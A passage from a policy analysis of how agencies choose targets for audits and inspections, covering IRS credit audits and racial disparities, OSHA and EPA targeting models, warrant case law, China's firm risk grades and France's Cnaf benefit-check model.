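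In the study, ranking cases by return on cost raised the amount found to $21.1 billion and aimed almost all audits at people with lower incomes. Predicting amounts no longer protected them, because audits of people in the highest tenth of incomes could cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. A challenger who wins a better prediction target can therefore lose the benefit if managers then rank cases by return on cost.

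The $21.1 billion probably overstates what the IRS could collect. The simulation's estimates of unreported tax come from thorough random audits, but its cost estimates come from ordinary audits, many of which the IRS conducts by post. The IRS generally treats silence as an admission that the return was wrong, so an unanswered audit takes little staff time. The cost of auditing poorer people is therefore low partly because of the agency's own procedures. A fair test should use the same kind of audit to measure both the money found and the cost.

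Fixing the number of audits is still the clearest way to isolate the effect of an objective. Fixing the budget shows what the agency could do next year with its present staff. A challenger needs both results, because an agency shown only the first will dismiss it as unaffordable.

### Counting silence as success

The IRS often judges its audits by the no-change rate, the share that lead to no change in the tax due. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review of audits of refundable credits, found a serious problem with how this rate treats taxpayers who don't respond. If a taxpayer doesn't reply before the IRS pays a refund, the agency withholds the money and records a "change". A low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agency leaves honest people alone. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of audits from the main selection system for these credits ended because the taxpayer did not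 respond.

Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in each of two groups. In the first, 40 do not reply and 10 prove that their returns were correct. In the second, 5 do not reply and 12 prove theirs were correct.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| No-change rate, counting silence as a change | 10% | 12% |
| No-change rate among people who replied | 17% | 13% |

Audits of the first group look better on the official rate, but audits of the second look better on the rate among people who replied. An agency that plans next year's audits from the official rate may learn to choose people who are unlikely to reply. This could affect the racial gap because, according to IRS officials, Black taxpayers are less likely to reply.

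However, the officials also told GAO that past research had not suggested that large numbers of people who did not respond were entitled to the EITC. They estimated that counting non-responses as errors overstated errors to a similar degree for Black and other taxpayers, but accepted that some people who did not respond were probably eligible. To settle this, the agency would need to follow up a random sample of unanswered audits until it knew what each taxpayer was entitled to.

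GAO found one comparison in which the objective seemed to matter little. When IRS staff plan how many audits of each type to conduct, they can adjust the weights on four goals: money gained, no-change rate, length of the audit and response rate. Officials said that different weights tended to produce similar plans. GAO thought this might mean that the IRS could add fairness between groups as a goal without losing much revenue. But all four goals operate within a plan for credit audits, so the finding is consistent with the much larger effect of looking for other unreported tax.

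### What the IRS changed

An earlier version of the racial study appeared in January 2023. On 15 May the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. He also acknowledged that the objective itself was open to change, saying the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues" instead of concentrating on EITC overclaims.

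In a second letter, on 18 September, Werfel reported that the IRS and the Treasury had confirmed the study's general findings. He said the agency would substantially reduce postal audits of refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It was testing two other ways of selecting EITC cases and promised to publish the results.

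These measures are not equivalent to a new objective. Suppose the IRS halved its EITC audits but kept the same ranking, and both groups' audit rates fell in proportion. Based on the 2014 data, the rate for Black claimants would fall from 3.00% to 1.50%, and the rate for the other group from 1.04% to 0.52%. Fewer people would be audited and the gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely to face an audit. The correction to the risk scores addresses prediction errors, and only the trials of other selection methods might have changed what the agency looked for.

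The IRS introduced a new machine-learning model for scoring credit claims in 2024. It replaced a 2009 model that predicted whether an audit would lead to a change. In a pilot, the new model selected largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate, but many of its audits ended without an adequate reply. The IRS also measured how much money the pilot gained, which is better than only counting changes, but this doesn't show whether the model gives any weight to unreported business income.

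The 2024 review made six recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them:

- Calculate the no-change rate with and without unanswered and inadequately answered audits.
- Write guidance on using research about fairness when planning audits.
- Review the data, assumptions and other parts of the selection models systematically.
- Write guidance on checking the main selection system for demographic bias.
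- Judge that system by further measures, such as revenue protected.
- Assess the outside databases on children and custody.

In July 2026 GAO still listed all six as open. Its latest progress notes were from January 2025, when the IRS had promised to present three no-change rates in June 2025 and to complete the planning guidance by January 2026. The IRS may have done more since, but a challenger can now ask for the rates and the guidance by name.

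Meanwhile the agency lost much of the staff it would need for more complicated audits. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, 35% less than the year before. By January 2026 the IRS had 17,517 people working on audits and collection, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS hired more than 4,000 people during 2026, but its total headcount hardly changed.

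The studies suggest that having fewer experienced auditors could shift the objective towards cheap postal audits, which fall mainly on people with lower incomes. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the share of refundable credits paid wrongly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, about $28.1 billion. Officials who must reduce that share also have a reason to keep looking for overclaimed credits, even if other audits would find more unreported tax.

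Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that, as of September 2026, IRS audits focused overwhelmingly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers. A smaller workforce could produce a similar pattern, so this does not prove that the agency kept its old objective. New software makes it harder to find out whether it did. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS now has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them. A challenger should check that any test the IRS offers covers its current model, because the study of race describes audits under an earlier system.

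### Testing without the agency's files

Few challengers will see individual tax returns. Both studies depended on cooperation with the Treasury and the IRS, and the Treasury reviewed the study on race before publication to protect confidential information. Outsiders can still make much of the argument using totals.

The most useful table shows the types of error that random audits found in each group. In the EITC data, errors about dependants were 1.6 times as common among Black claimants as among other claimants, while other claimants were about four times as likely to be in the top 1% for hidden business income. These two comparisons alone would have suggested that searching for overclaimed credits and searching for the largest amounts of unreported tax would reach different people. They would not have shown how large the change would be, which depends on how well a model can find each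 type of error.

Public data on places can reveal a burden on a racial group even if the agency does not record race. Elzayn and colleagues cite a 2019 article by Kim Bloomquist, who estimated audit rates by county and found that the ten most heavily audited counties were predominantly Black. That finding came years before anyone linked audits to individual estimates of race. It could not establish the cause, because people in those counties might have claimed different credits or made different mistakes. But the finding, together with a government document that states what the system looks for, gives an auditor or a parliamentary committee good reason to request the full test. The 2024 review began with a request from the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee.

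The request should specify the comparison so that the agency can't change several things at once. It should name the random cases, the present target and one alternative, and ask the agency to select the same number of cases under each target, then repeat this with the same budget for each. For each version, the agency should report how many people from each group it would select, how many checks would find nothing, how much error it would find in each direction, and what the checks would cost. These are totals, so the agency can publish them without releasing anyone's file or its model's weights.

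The French family benefit fund, for example, could use its 12,000 random files to compare its present target with one that also counts underpayments. The local offices check about 1.2% of households from the ranked list each year, and the same share of the random files is only 144. If half of the selected households were single parents, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The test could therefore detect a reversal like the one in the EITC data, but not a small difference. The fund could make it more precise by pooling several years of random checks, as the American researchers did.

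## Disputing how firms are chosen for inspection

Factory inspections can protect workers and neighbours, so some of the people affected will want more of them. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered whether safety inspectors need a warrant. The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, filed briefs supporting the inspectors, while the US Chamber of Commerce and associations of farmers and small businesses filed briefs supporting the firm.

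The harm to a firm is mostly financial. Watson's *Heterogeneous Enforcement* compared US plants that safety inspectors had fined with similar plants they had not fined. Fines of more than $100 per worker made a plant about 70% more likely to close, while plants with low fines became less likely to close. An earlier Californian study of randomly chosen inspections detected no harm to firms' survival, jobs or sales, its researchers told Capital & Main. Both results can be right, because an average over all inspections may hide a few ruinous fines. Workers also lose if a plant closes, so their interests are not always opposed to the owner's.

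Firms can often afford to litigate, too, and a dispute over one warrant can last for years.

### Predicting injuries and preventing them

From 1999 to 2014, the largest inspection programme of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) targeted workplaces with high injury rates. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and compared their injuries per 100 full-time workers. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on a list, it entered the number of visits it could manage, and OSHA's software picked that many workplaces from the list at random.

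Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery as an experiment to measure the effect of an inspection. They compared workplaces that the software had drawn with others on the same lists, using 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010. Over the next five years, each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep somebody away from work), a fall of 9%. The lottery covered only workplaces with bad records, so it could not measure how common hazards were across all workplaces, as a random audit could.

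Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a commentary on the study, quotes the researchers' estimate that an inspection was worth about $125,000 to society, roughly 35 times its cost to OSHA. It also quotes their comparison of the programme with three other ways of choosing the same number of workplaces to inspect.

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries averted, relative to the actual programme |
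|---|---|
| High injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted | 2.1 |
| Largest reduction predicted from an inspection | 2.2 |

The best of these methods would have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over the decade, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the researchers' own summary in The Regulatory Review. But simply using four years of injury records achieves three quarters of the improvement, because four bad years suggest a lasting problem, while a single year's rate can reflect one freak accident. Conversable Economist concludes that a regulator could use machine learning to find out how much it might gain, and then adopt a simple rule that it can explain. Such a rule would also help firms and unions challenge the choice of firms, because they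 could work out the ranking score with a calculator.

Part of the gain may come from choosing larger workplaces. The actual programme ranked workplaces by their injury rate, while the models predicted the number of injuries. A plant with 50 workers and a yearly rate of 12 injuries per 100 workers has six injuries a year, while a plant with 1,000 workers and a rate of 8 has 80, so ranking by number instead of rate moves the large plant ahead of the small one. A large plant probably also takes longer to inspect, and the comparison held the number of inspections constant, but not the hours they took. People in small, dangerous workplaces could reasonably object that the new ranking would leave them with less protection.

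### Two factories

The last two rows of the table rest on different quantities. Let *Y*₀ be the number of serious injuries a workplace will have without an inspection, and *Y*₁ the number with one. Predicted harm is *Y*₀. Preventable harm is

*Y*₀ − *Y*₁.

Suppose an inspector has time to visit either a foundry or a bottling plant.

| Over five years | Foundry | Bottling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries without an inspection | 40 | 16 |
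| Share that an inspection would prevent | 5% | 25% |
| Injuries prevented | 2 | 4 |

An agency that ranks by predicted harm inspects the foundry, while one that ranks by preventable harm inspects the bottling plant and spares two more people from injury. The foundry has 2.5 times as many injuries, so the rankings disagree only if the share of injuries an inspection prevents is more than 2.5 times as large at the bottling plant. If an inspection prevented 9% of injuries everywhere, the foundry would rank first under both objectives. Workplaces that differ greatly in their number of injuries, but not in how they respond to inspectors, will rank in much the same order under both objectives, which may explain why the two did about equally well for OSHA.

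The foundry's workers should ask why an inspection would prevent so little. The foundry may already use every known safeguard, in which case the inspector is more useful elsewhere, or its owner may ignore inspectors. The Regulatory Review article describes the best targets as workplaces "particularly responsive to inspections", so an agency with this objective might not inspect the most stubborn employers. The estimate is also for an ordinary inspection. A heavier fine or a second visit might prevent far more than 5%, and the workers could ask the agency to estimate that too.

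Preventable harm is also harder to verify, because nobody can observe both *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ for the same workplace. Johnson and colleagues could check their predictions of *Y*₀ against injury counts at workplaces that OSHA did not inspect, and the predictions explained about 68% of the variation in those counts. To estimate preventable harm, they used a causal forest, a method that groups similar workplaces and compares those that the lottery selected with those it did not. They acknowledge in their appendix that they can't test these estimates on new workplaces as they tested the injury predictions.

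Across groups of workplaces on the lists for 2007 to 2010, OSHA's inspections prevented roughly 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those where inspections were estimated to reduce injuries most. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that predicted harm is the better objective. But an agency that wants to rank workplaces by preventable harm has only weak evidence that this more complicated method would protect more people.

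All these rankings depend on employers' own injury reports. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply, and misses firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet caused grave harm. An inspection can also change the reports, because a firm may keep fuller records after a citation or hide injuries to avoid another visit. Johnson and colleagues checked their results by leaving out every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor records, but this does not help workers whose employers keep poor records and have never been caught.

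### When every violation counts the same

Neighbours of a polluting plant have a similar interest in the choice of objective. In 2019 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act by 2022. Plants that discharge into rivers and lakes must report their discharges and need a permit, which limits each pollutant. Broadly, a plant is in significant noncompliance if, within six months, it exceeds the limit for a pollutant four times by any amount, or twice by a set margin (40% for conventional pollutants such as nitrogen and 20% for toxic ones such as most metals). Plants that fail to report also count.

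Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, tested what would happen if the EPA used a model to choose plants for warnings, advice or inspections. They trained two random forests on the same 27 facts about each permit. One predicted whether the plant would be in significant noncompliance because of its discharges. The other predicted how far it would exceed its limits, using the total

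*E* = Σ *pᵢ*/40 + Σ *pⱼ*/20,

where each *pᵢ* is the percentage by which a conventional pollutant exceeds its limit, and each *pⱼ* the same for a toxic one.

Suppose one plant exceeds its nitrogen limit by 50% twice in six months and another by 1,000% twice. Both are in significant noncompliance, so they count the same under the yes-or-no target. Their totals under the second target are 2.5 and 50, so the worse polluter ranks far higher.

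Each model selected 1,392 permits, and about half of each selection was the same.

| | Predicting whether | Predicting how far |
|---|---|---|
| Selected plants in significant noncompliance | 97% | 87% |
| Average excess, all pollutants combined | 116% | 210% |
| Average minority share of the local population | 16.7% | 19% |
| Average population per square mile nearby | about 400 | nearly 700 |

The yes-or-no target finds more violators but smaller violations, and directs attention to whiter, more rural places. The racial difference is modest, far short of the reversal in the American tax data. With perfect knowledge of the discharges, it would have been about four percentage points, so prediction errors roughly halved it. There was no clear difference in household income. The measure is also crude, because it treats 50% too much nitrogen as equal to 50% too much phosphorus, and a small plant's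 excess as equal to a large one's. Benami and colleagues point out that the real harm depends on the condition of the water and on who lives nearby.

The distribution of the violations is a stronger argument against the EPA's goal. Among the larger set of individual permits with nitrogen discharges and a significant violation in 2018, the half with the smallest excesses accounted for only 1.8% of the total percentage over the limits, while a single permit accounted for 40%. The EPA could therefore have halved the number of these violators while leaving almost all of the excess in place. More than half of the individual permits in significant noncompliance had that status because of missing reports, so the agency might even have met its goal largely through better reporting.

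The same caution applies to impressive figures about detection. Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, calculated that sending inspectors to high-risk facilities could detect over seven times as many violations as current practice. Someone living downstream of a large polluter would want to know how serious the additional violations were.

The EPA also left out of the initiative about 37,800 facilities with general permits, which cover many similar dischargers on standard terms. States decide which kind of permit to use, so the initiative may exclude a sewage plant in Virginia but include a similar one in North Carolina. The average minority share of the population was 24% around the excluded facilities, compared with about 19% around the included ones. The EPA excluded these facilities because states did not yet have to send it electronic reports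 for general permits, but many of them reported anyway. Even if a neighbourhood group got the EPA to adopt a better prediction target, the model might still not score its local plant.

### What a firm can learn from a warrant

On 11 September 1975 an OSHA inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm's president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said that no one had, and that the firm had simply turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let him into the working area without a warrant.

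The US Supreme Court ruled for the firm by five votes to three. If an owner refuses entry, OSHA needs a warrant. It can get one without evidence that the firm has broken a rule, by showing that it chose the firm under a plan with "specific neutral criteria", such as the number of workers in each industry and how often inspectors should visit. The court wanted to prevent inspectors in the field from deciding for themselves whom to search.

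The warrant requirement gives a firm a way to learn why an agency selected it. In its application in the Barlow's case, OSHA said that the inspection was part of a programme, but did not describe the programme or explain why the firm fell within it. It had to do both in later applications. The requirement has exceptions. The US Supreme Court had already allowed inspections without a warrant in closely regulated trades such as liquor and firearms, and in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) it applied similar reasoning to mines and quarries.

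Mosher Steel tested how much further a firm could go in disputing its selection for inspection. The Justice Department's brief in *Mosher Steel Company v. Brock* (1986) describes how OSHA had selected the company's plant in Birmingham, Alabama. The agency listed industries with above-average injury rates, bought the names of firms in those industries from a marketing company, and removed firms it had recently inspected. Mosher's industry ranked 28th of the 250 most hazardous in the state, and the plant was 128th of 459 on the local list. The plant had about 250 workers and had not had a complete inspection since 1976.

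Mosher argued that the plan was unreasonable and discriminatory, and demanded the documents on how OSHA had designed it. A district court agreed. The appeals court reversed, holding that a judge may look only at what OSHA had put before the magistrate who issued the warrant, unless the firm shows that the application contained a deliberate or reckless falsehood. Judge Tuttle dissented, warning that "a mere surface examination of the plan" might not reveal whether OSHA had developed and operated it neutrally. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1987, more than three years after OSHA obtained the warrant.

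Another appeals court agreed in 1988. According to the Justice Department's brief in *Industrial Steel Products Co., Inc. v. McLaughlin*, the court accepted injury rates, workforce size and the time since the last inspection as neutral criteria. The firms had used local business directories to argue that some competitors were missing from OSHA's lists. The court found the gaps insubstantial and attributed them to OSHA's use of national directories.

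Firms are more likely to succeed in challenging an inspection when the agency has not followed its own plan for selecting firms. In *USA v. Mar-Jac Poultry, Inc.* (2018), OSHA wanted to search a poultry plant for more hazards than it had specific grounds to suspect. It based the wider search on the plant's injury logs and a regional programme for the poultry industry. A district court quashed the warrant, partly because OSHA had not shown that it used the programme to select the plant. The appeals court also rejected the wider search, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects OSHA Effort to Expand Inspection Based on Injury Records* explains.

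In all these cases the courts asked whether the criteria were neutral and whether the agency had applied them to the firm, not whether other criteria would prevent more injuries. Ranking by predicted harm would probably pass their test, and so might ranking by preventable harm, even though the two would send inspectors to different factories. An agency that used a causal forest would have more to explain, because a magistrate who sees only a score can't tell whether neutral criteria produced it. A firm selected this way could reasonably ask that the warrant application include the prediction target and the list of inputs.

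The Virginia Supreme Court was more demanding in a 1985 case that another Mosher business won under state law. It required specific facts about how the state agency identified dangerous industries, compiled its lists and selected the employer. But it did not decide whether a firm could demand evidence about how officials had designed the plan.

### When nobody comes to inspect

Workers and neighbours face the opposite problem when a firm is not inspected. Prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and the agency refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*, one reason is that an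 agency that does nothing is usually not using its power against anyone's liberty or property. Another is that its decision resembles a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

These reasons apply better to a decision about an execution drug or a single permit than to a ranking that determines which of thousands of workplaces inspectors will ever visit. But courts would also find it difficult to judge whether one neglected factory should be inspected ahead of all the others that need the same inspectors.

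Challengers can overcome the presumption if the statute gives the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers, but this condition can be hard to meet. When a group asked a court to review the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action, the court found sufficient standards in neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the commission's regulations, according to a Justice Department brief. The court also rejected the argument that the commission had abdicated its responsibilities.

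US workplace safety law gives workers a more definite right. They or their representatives can request an inspection in writing, and if the Labor Department finds reasonable grounds to believe that a violation or danger exists, it must inspect as soon as practicable. The foundry's workers could use this to get an inspection even if the ranking would not have led to one. However, they would need to know of a particular hazard, and a successful request would not change the ranking.

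An agency that used complaints as its prediction target would create a different bias, because it could overlook pollution in places where people are less able to report it. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which presents a system for screening possible breaches of environmental permits, cites a national Chinese dataset in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of citizens' complaints. The number of complaints also varied with local income and internet access. The system therefore treats complaints as background information rather than proof of a breach.

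### China's grades for firms

China uses risk grades to help decide how often to inspect firms. In January 2022, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) published a plan to classify companies nationwide. Mondaq's *China's SAMR Introduces New Rules to Advance the Classified Management* describes four levels, from A (low risk) to D (high risk), based on how likely a firm is to act illegally or dishonestly. Regulators may inspect A firms less often, and China Briefing's *China's Corporate Credit Risk Classification System* reports that riskier firms face more frequent random inspections.

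Like the EPA's yes-or-no target, the grade reflects how likely a breach is, not how harmful it would be. A shop that repeatedly breaks minor rules could receive a worse grade than a chemical plant with a small chance of a disaster, unless officials adjust for the type of business. The policy clearly benefits firms with good records, which spend less time with inspectors.

A firm with a poor record has two main ways to improve it. It can challenge incorrect entries in the national company register, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2019) advised its clients. If the entry is correct, it can apply for "credit repair". According to *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the waiting time depends on the severity of the misconduct. Authorities display minor records, such as small fines, for up to three months, and more serious "general" ones for between three months and a year.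 A firm can apply for repair after the minimum period, and the authorities remove the record automatically after the maximum.

Many firms use these procedures. China Briefing's *New Rules Allow Businesses to Remove Operational Violations from Public Records*, which covers measures in force since May 2025, reports that the national register had stopped displaying such information for more than five million enterprises.

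Neither procedure lets a firm challenge the rating criteria. If SAMR gives too much weight to late paperwork, a firm can correct a false record of it or wait for a true one to expire, but the next late form will count just as much. The authorities keep control of the criteria. A SAMR official told China Daily that the regulator would continue to improve the index behind the grades, and according to the CMS guide, industry authorities may set their own standards for classifying misconduct.

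China Briefing's *China's Social Credit System* describes a national catalogue that lists the only credit information government bodies may collect. The state planning commission and the central bank update it annually. A firm might therefore be able to object to a type of record that is missing from the catalogue, which comes closer to challenging the criteria than correcting a single entry does. But it could not use the catalogue to dispute how much weight a permitted record receives.

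SAMR can also use the records for new purposes. Trivium China's *Beijing turns to corporate credit system in fight against involution* (2026) reports that the regulator is using company credit files against "involution-style competition", a Chinese term for destructive competition such as relentless price-cutting. Companies with poor ratings can lose access to public contracts, subsidies and bank loans. A firm that keeps its safety and tax records clean could therefore still risk a poor rating because of its prices.

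The criteria may soon matter more. CMS notes that China does not yet give each company a single overall score, but on 2 April 2026 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to move gradually towards a unified evaluation. Once many agencies rely on the same evaluation, a firm will find it harder to get a criterion changed, so trade associations have good reason to raise any objections while officials are still designing the evaluation.

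## Asking the agency to change the objective

Benefit claimants seldom have a trade association to speak for them, but some agencies give claimants' representatives seats on an ethics committee or a users' panel. Members can put questions about the objective to the people who chose it, without first finding a household that the system has harmed. The published minutes of France's national family benefit fund, Cnaf, show what members can obtain this way. Critics have meanwhile taken Cnaf to court over the same system.

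### What the committee asked

Cnaf set up its ethics committee in March 2025, while preparing the model that its offices have used since January 2026. The members are outside experts, anti-poverty and human-rights associations, representatives of the fund's board (including a union and an employers' organisation) and senior staff. At the committee's meeting on 6 October, someone asked why the model targets only overpayments when errors go in both directions, according to the minutes (Cnaf, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes*, 2025). Cnaf gave its usual reason, that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with only 10% of underpayments.

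A smaller group continued the discussion a month later, and Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) summarises that meeting. The table lists the main requests from both meetings and their outcomes.

| Request | Cnaf's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why the model leaves out underpayments | Most of them get corrected anyway | More figures on underpayments, same target |
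| Show what a 1,000-euro threshold would do | Testing it would take a disproportionate amount of work | No test |
| Look for indirect discrimination against single parents | The risk comes from the benefit rules, not from social groups | The November working group |
| Compare the model's ranking with the checks that inspectors carry out | Possible once the model has been in use for a while | A plan to monitor who gets checked |
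| Discuss people who do not claim what they are owed | Already planned for December | A separate item on the agenda |

Members obtained explanations, statistics and a promise of monitoring, all useful to anyone who later challenges the model, but the objective did not change. Cnaf's first two answers are worth testing because one relies on figures and the other on a judgement about effort.

### Less weight or none

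Let *O* be the expected overpayment in a file and *U* the expected underpayment. Let *r*ₒ and *r*ᵤ be the shares of each that would still be uncorrected after two years if nobody checked the file. The lasting error that a check could remove is then

*r*ₒ*O* + *r*ᵤ*U*.

Cnaf's figures give 0.6*O* + 0.1*U*, so a euro underpaid should count for one-sixth as much as a euro overpaid, but the model's target gives underpayments no weight.

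The difference may be small in practice. Take the four files from the first section, of which the office could check two:

| File | Expected error | Direction | Expected to last two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €270 | Overpaid | €162 |
| B | €800 | Overpaid | €480 |
| C | €1,200 | Overpaid | €720 |
| D | €1,050 | Underpaid | €105 |

The office would still choose B and C. If every underpayment has the same 10% chance of lasting, an underpayment has to be more than six times as large as an overpayment to be chosen instead, and Cnaf's simpler target will often select the same files.

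But an average of 10% probably covers very different cases. One claimant may notice within a month that money is missing, while another never learns that she qualified for more. If D's underpayment had a 50% chance of lasting, its value would rise to €525 and the office would check D instead of B. Cnaf already uses a six-month minimum to distinguish among overpayments, and it could define a lasting underpayment in a similar way. Cnaf's figures are therefore a good reason to give the typical underpayment less weight, but not to ignore all underpayments.

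The percentages also fit badly with the French indicator of errors that remain after 24 months, which for 2024 was 5.4 billion euros overpaid and 1.4 billion underpaid. If those sums were 60% and 10% of the original errors, the original errors would have been 9 billion euros of overpayments and 14 billion of underpayments. That would contradict Cnaf's other reason for its target, that overpayments outweigh underpayments. Most likely, the percentages count errors rather than euros, or the two calculations cover different periods or benefits. A committee member should ask which it is. About a fifth of the money still in error after two years is owed to claimants, and that figure already excludes errors that people corrected themselves.

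Cnaf can also point to the underpayments that its inspectors find while looking for overpayments. According to the Caf's note on the model, underpayments make up 25% of the sums corrected in checks, which for 2024 is roughly 420 million euros out of 1.68 billion. But that total covers 31.5 million checks, of which 92% were automatic corrections after an exchange of data with bodies such as the employment service, and the model chose fewer than 1%. The 25% is therefore very weak evidence of what the model's own checks find. Cnaf could find out by comparing the average underpayment in its highest-scoring random files with the average in all the random files. If the high-scoring files contain more, a search for overpayments also helps people who are owed money.

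Finding an overpayment early helps the household too, because it limits the debt the household must repay. But an underpaid family may have gone without rent money for a year before anyone corrected the error, and a measure taken after two years misses that harm. An inspection is also a heavy-handed way to tell people that they are owed money. Cnaf already uses its data to choose people for campaigns about benefits they may be missing, so it could rank likely underpayments on a second list and send letters instead.

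### When a correction raises the score

Leaving underpayments out of the objective affects which behaviour looks suspicious, as well as which files get priority. Since March 2025, claimants of two benefits, the minimum income (RSA) and an in-work supplement, have received quarterly income declarations that Cnaf fills in with data from employers and other agencies. Claimants can correct wrong figures. The Caf reported in April 2026 that they had accepted 96% of these declarations unchanged.

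The new model raises a household's score if the household has lowered its pre-filled income in at least two declarations, by an average of more than 150 euros a month, and the unit that verifies such corrections has not dealt with them. This multiplies the odds of a long, large overpayment by 2.9, where the odds are the chance that the overpayment exists divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a household with an 18% chance, the odds rise from 0.22 to 0.64, which corresponds to a chance of 39%. Its risk therefore roughly doubles, although the October minutes describe the risk as 2.9 times as high.

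Cnaf told the committee that claimants rarely lower their pre-filled income figures and are usually wrong when they do, which is a sound reason to check these corrections. It also conceded that the pre-filled data sometimes contain errors, mostly because information arrives late. A claimant who correctly lowers an inflated figure has prevented an underpayment, but until somebody verifies her correction, her score rises as if she had hidden income. The committee could ask Cnaf to count a correction towards the score only after the unit has checked it, which would not require a new target.

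### The 600-euro threshold

Cnaf has kept its overpayment threshold at 600 euros since 2018, although benefits have risen with inflation. If benefits had risen by 20%, Cnaf would need a threshold of 720 euros to keep the old standard. The Caf acknowledge that the target now covers a wider population. Keeping the threshold at 600 euros has therefore shifted the objective towards smaller errors without anyone having to defend the change.

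According to the Caf's note, Cnaf kept the target after analysing several alternatives. The working group's minutes show that the analysis involved descriptive statistics, which Cnaf had presented to the committee in June 2025, and that no other threshold had seemed more relevant. Cnaf did not build a model for any of the alternatives. When the group asked about a threshold of 1,000 euros, Cnaf answered that it would have to build a complete model and select all the variables again.

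That is true of a model Cnaf intends to use, but a rough comparison needs much less work. Cnaf could take its 12,000 random files, keep the 17 variables it has already chosen, replace the column of outcomes with one for 1,000 euros, and fit the model again, which takes seconds on an ordinary computer. The result would be less accurate than a model with freshly selected variables, but it would show whether a different set of people moves into the top 5% of scores. If hardly anyone moved, Cnaf would have a much better answer than the one it gave, and if many people did, the full work would no longer look disproportionate.

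The committee could also ask why the threshold is in euros. Suppose two households are each overpaid for six months. One is entitled to 1,400 euros a month and receives 8% too much, or 672 euros in total. The other is entitled to 150 euros a month and receives 60% too much, or 540 euros in total. Only the first meets the target, although Cnaf overpaid the second by a far larger percentage. According to the Caf's own annex, receiving more than 200 euros a month "necessarily" raises the risk of being in the target. In the version of the model for months with pre-filled declarations, a household receiving more than 1,400 euros a month has 2.9 times the odds of being in the target compared with one receiving less than 200, other things being equal.

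People who receive the most in benefits usually depend on them the most. The Caf says it seems inevitable that the model reflects people's economic situation, because most benefits depend on income. Expressing the model's target as a percentage of the correct benefit would weaken that link. The agency would also find less money per check, so a manager with a financial target would have reason to resist the change.

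### Single parents at the top of the list

The working group used single parents as its test case. Most of the shares below come from the minutes. The first share follows from the fact that 31% of single parents' files contain a long, large overpayment, compared with 18% of all files.

| Group of files | Single parents' share |
|---|---|
| All claimants | about 16% |
| Files that meet the target | 27% |
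| Top 5% of scores, new model, months with pre-filled declarations | 40% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model, earlier months | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, previous model | 49% |

Single parents do have more errors of the kind that Cnaf looks for, which explains the rise from 16% to 27% but not the further increase. A perfect forecaster that drew at random from the files with these errors would select single parents 27% of the time. The model selects them more often because it ranks the easiest cases to predict at the top, and single parents' errors seem to be among them. Someone who wants to reduce the burden on single parents should therefore question the ranking as well as the target. For example, an office could draw files by lottery and give higher scores a better chance, though it would find fewer overpayments.

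Cnaf expects to carry out more checks from the list because pre-filled declarations have made other checks unnecessary, and the minutes present this as a way to spread the effects. With 138,000 checks (1% of households), about half would fall on single parents. With 690,000 (5%), the share would be 40% to 43%, but the number of single-parent households checked would roughly quadruple, from about 69,000 to at least 276,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a check burdens the household, and neither set of minutes contains an estimate of this.

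Cnaf told the committee that the model may prevent inspectors from selecting files purely by their own, possibly biased, criteria. That is a reasonable defence of having some system, but it doesn't help in choosing between two targets.

### From a refusal to a lawsuit

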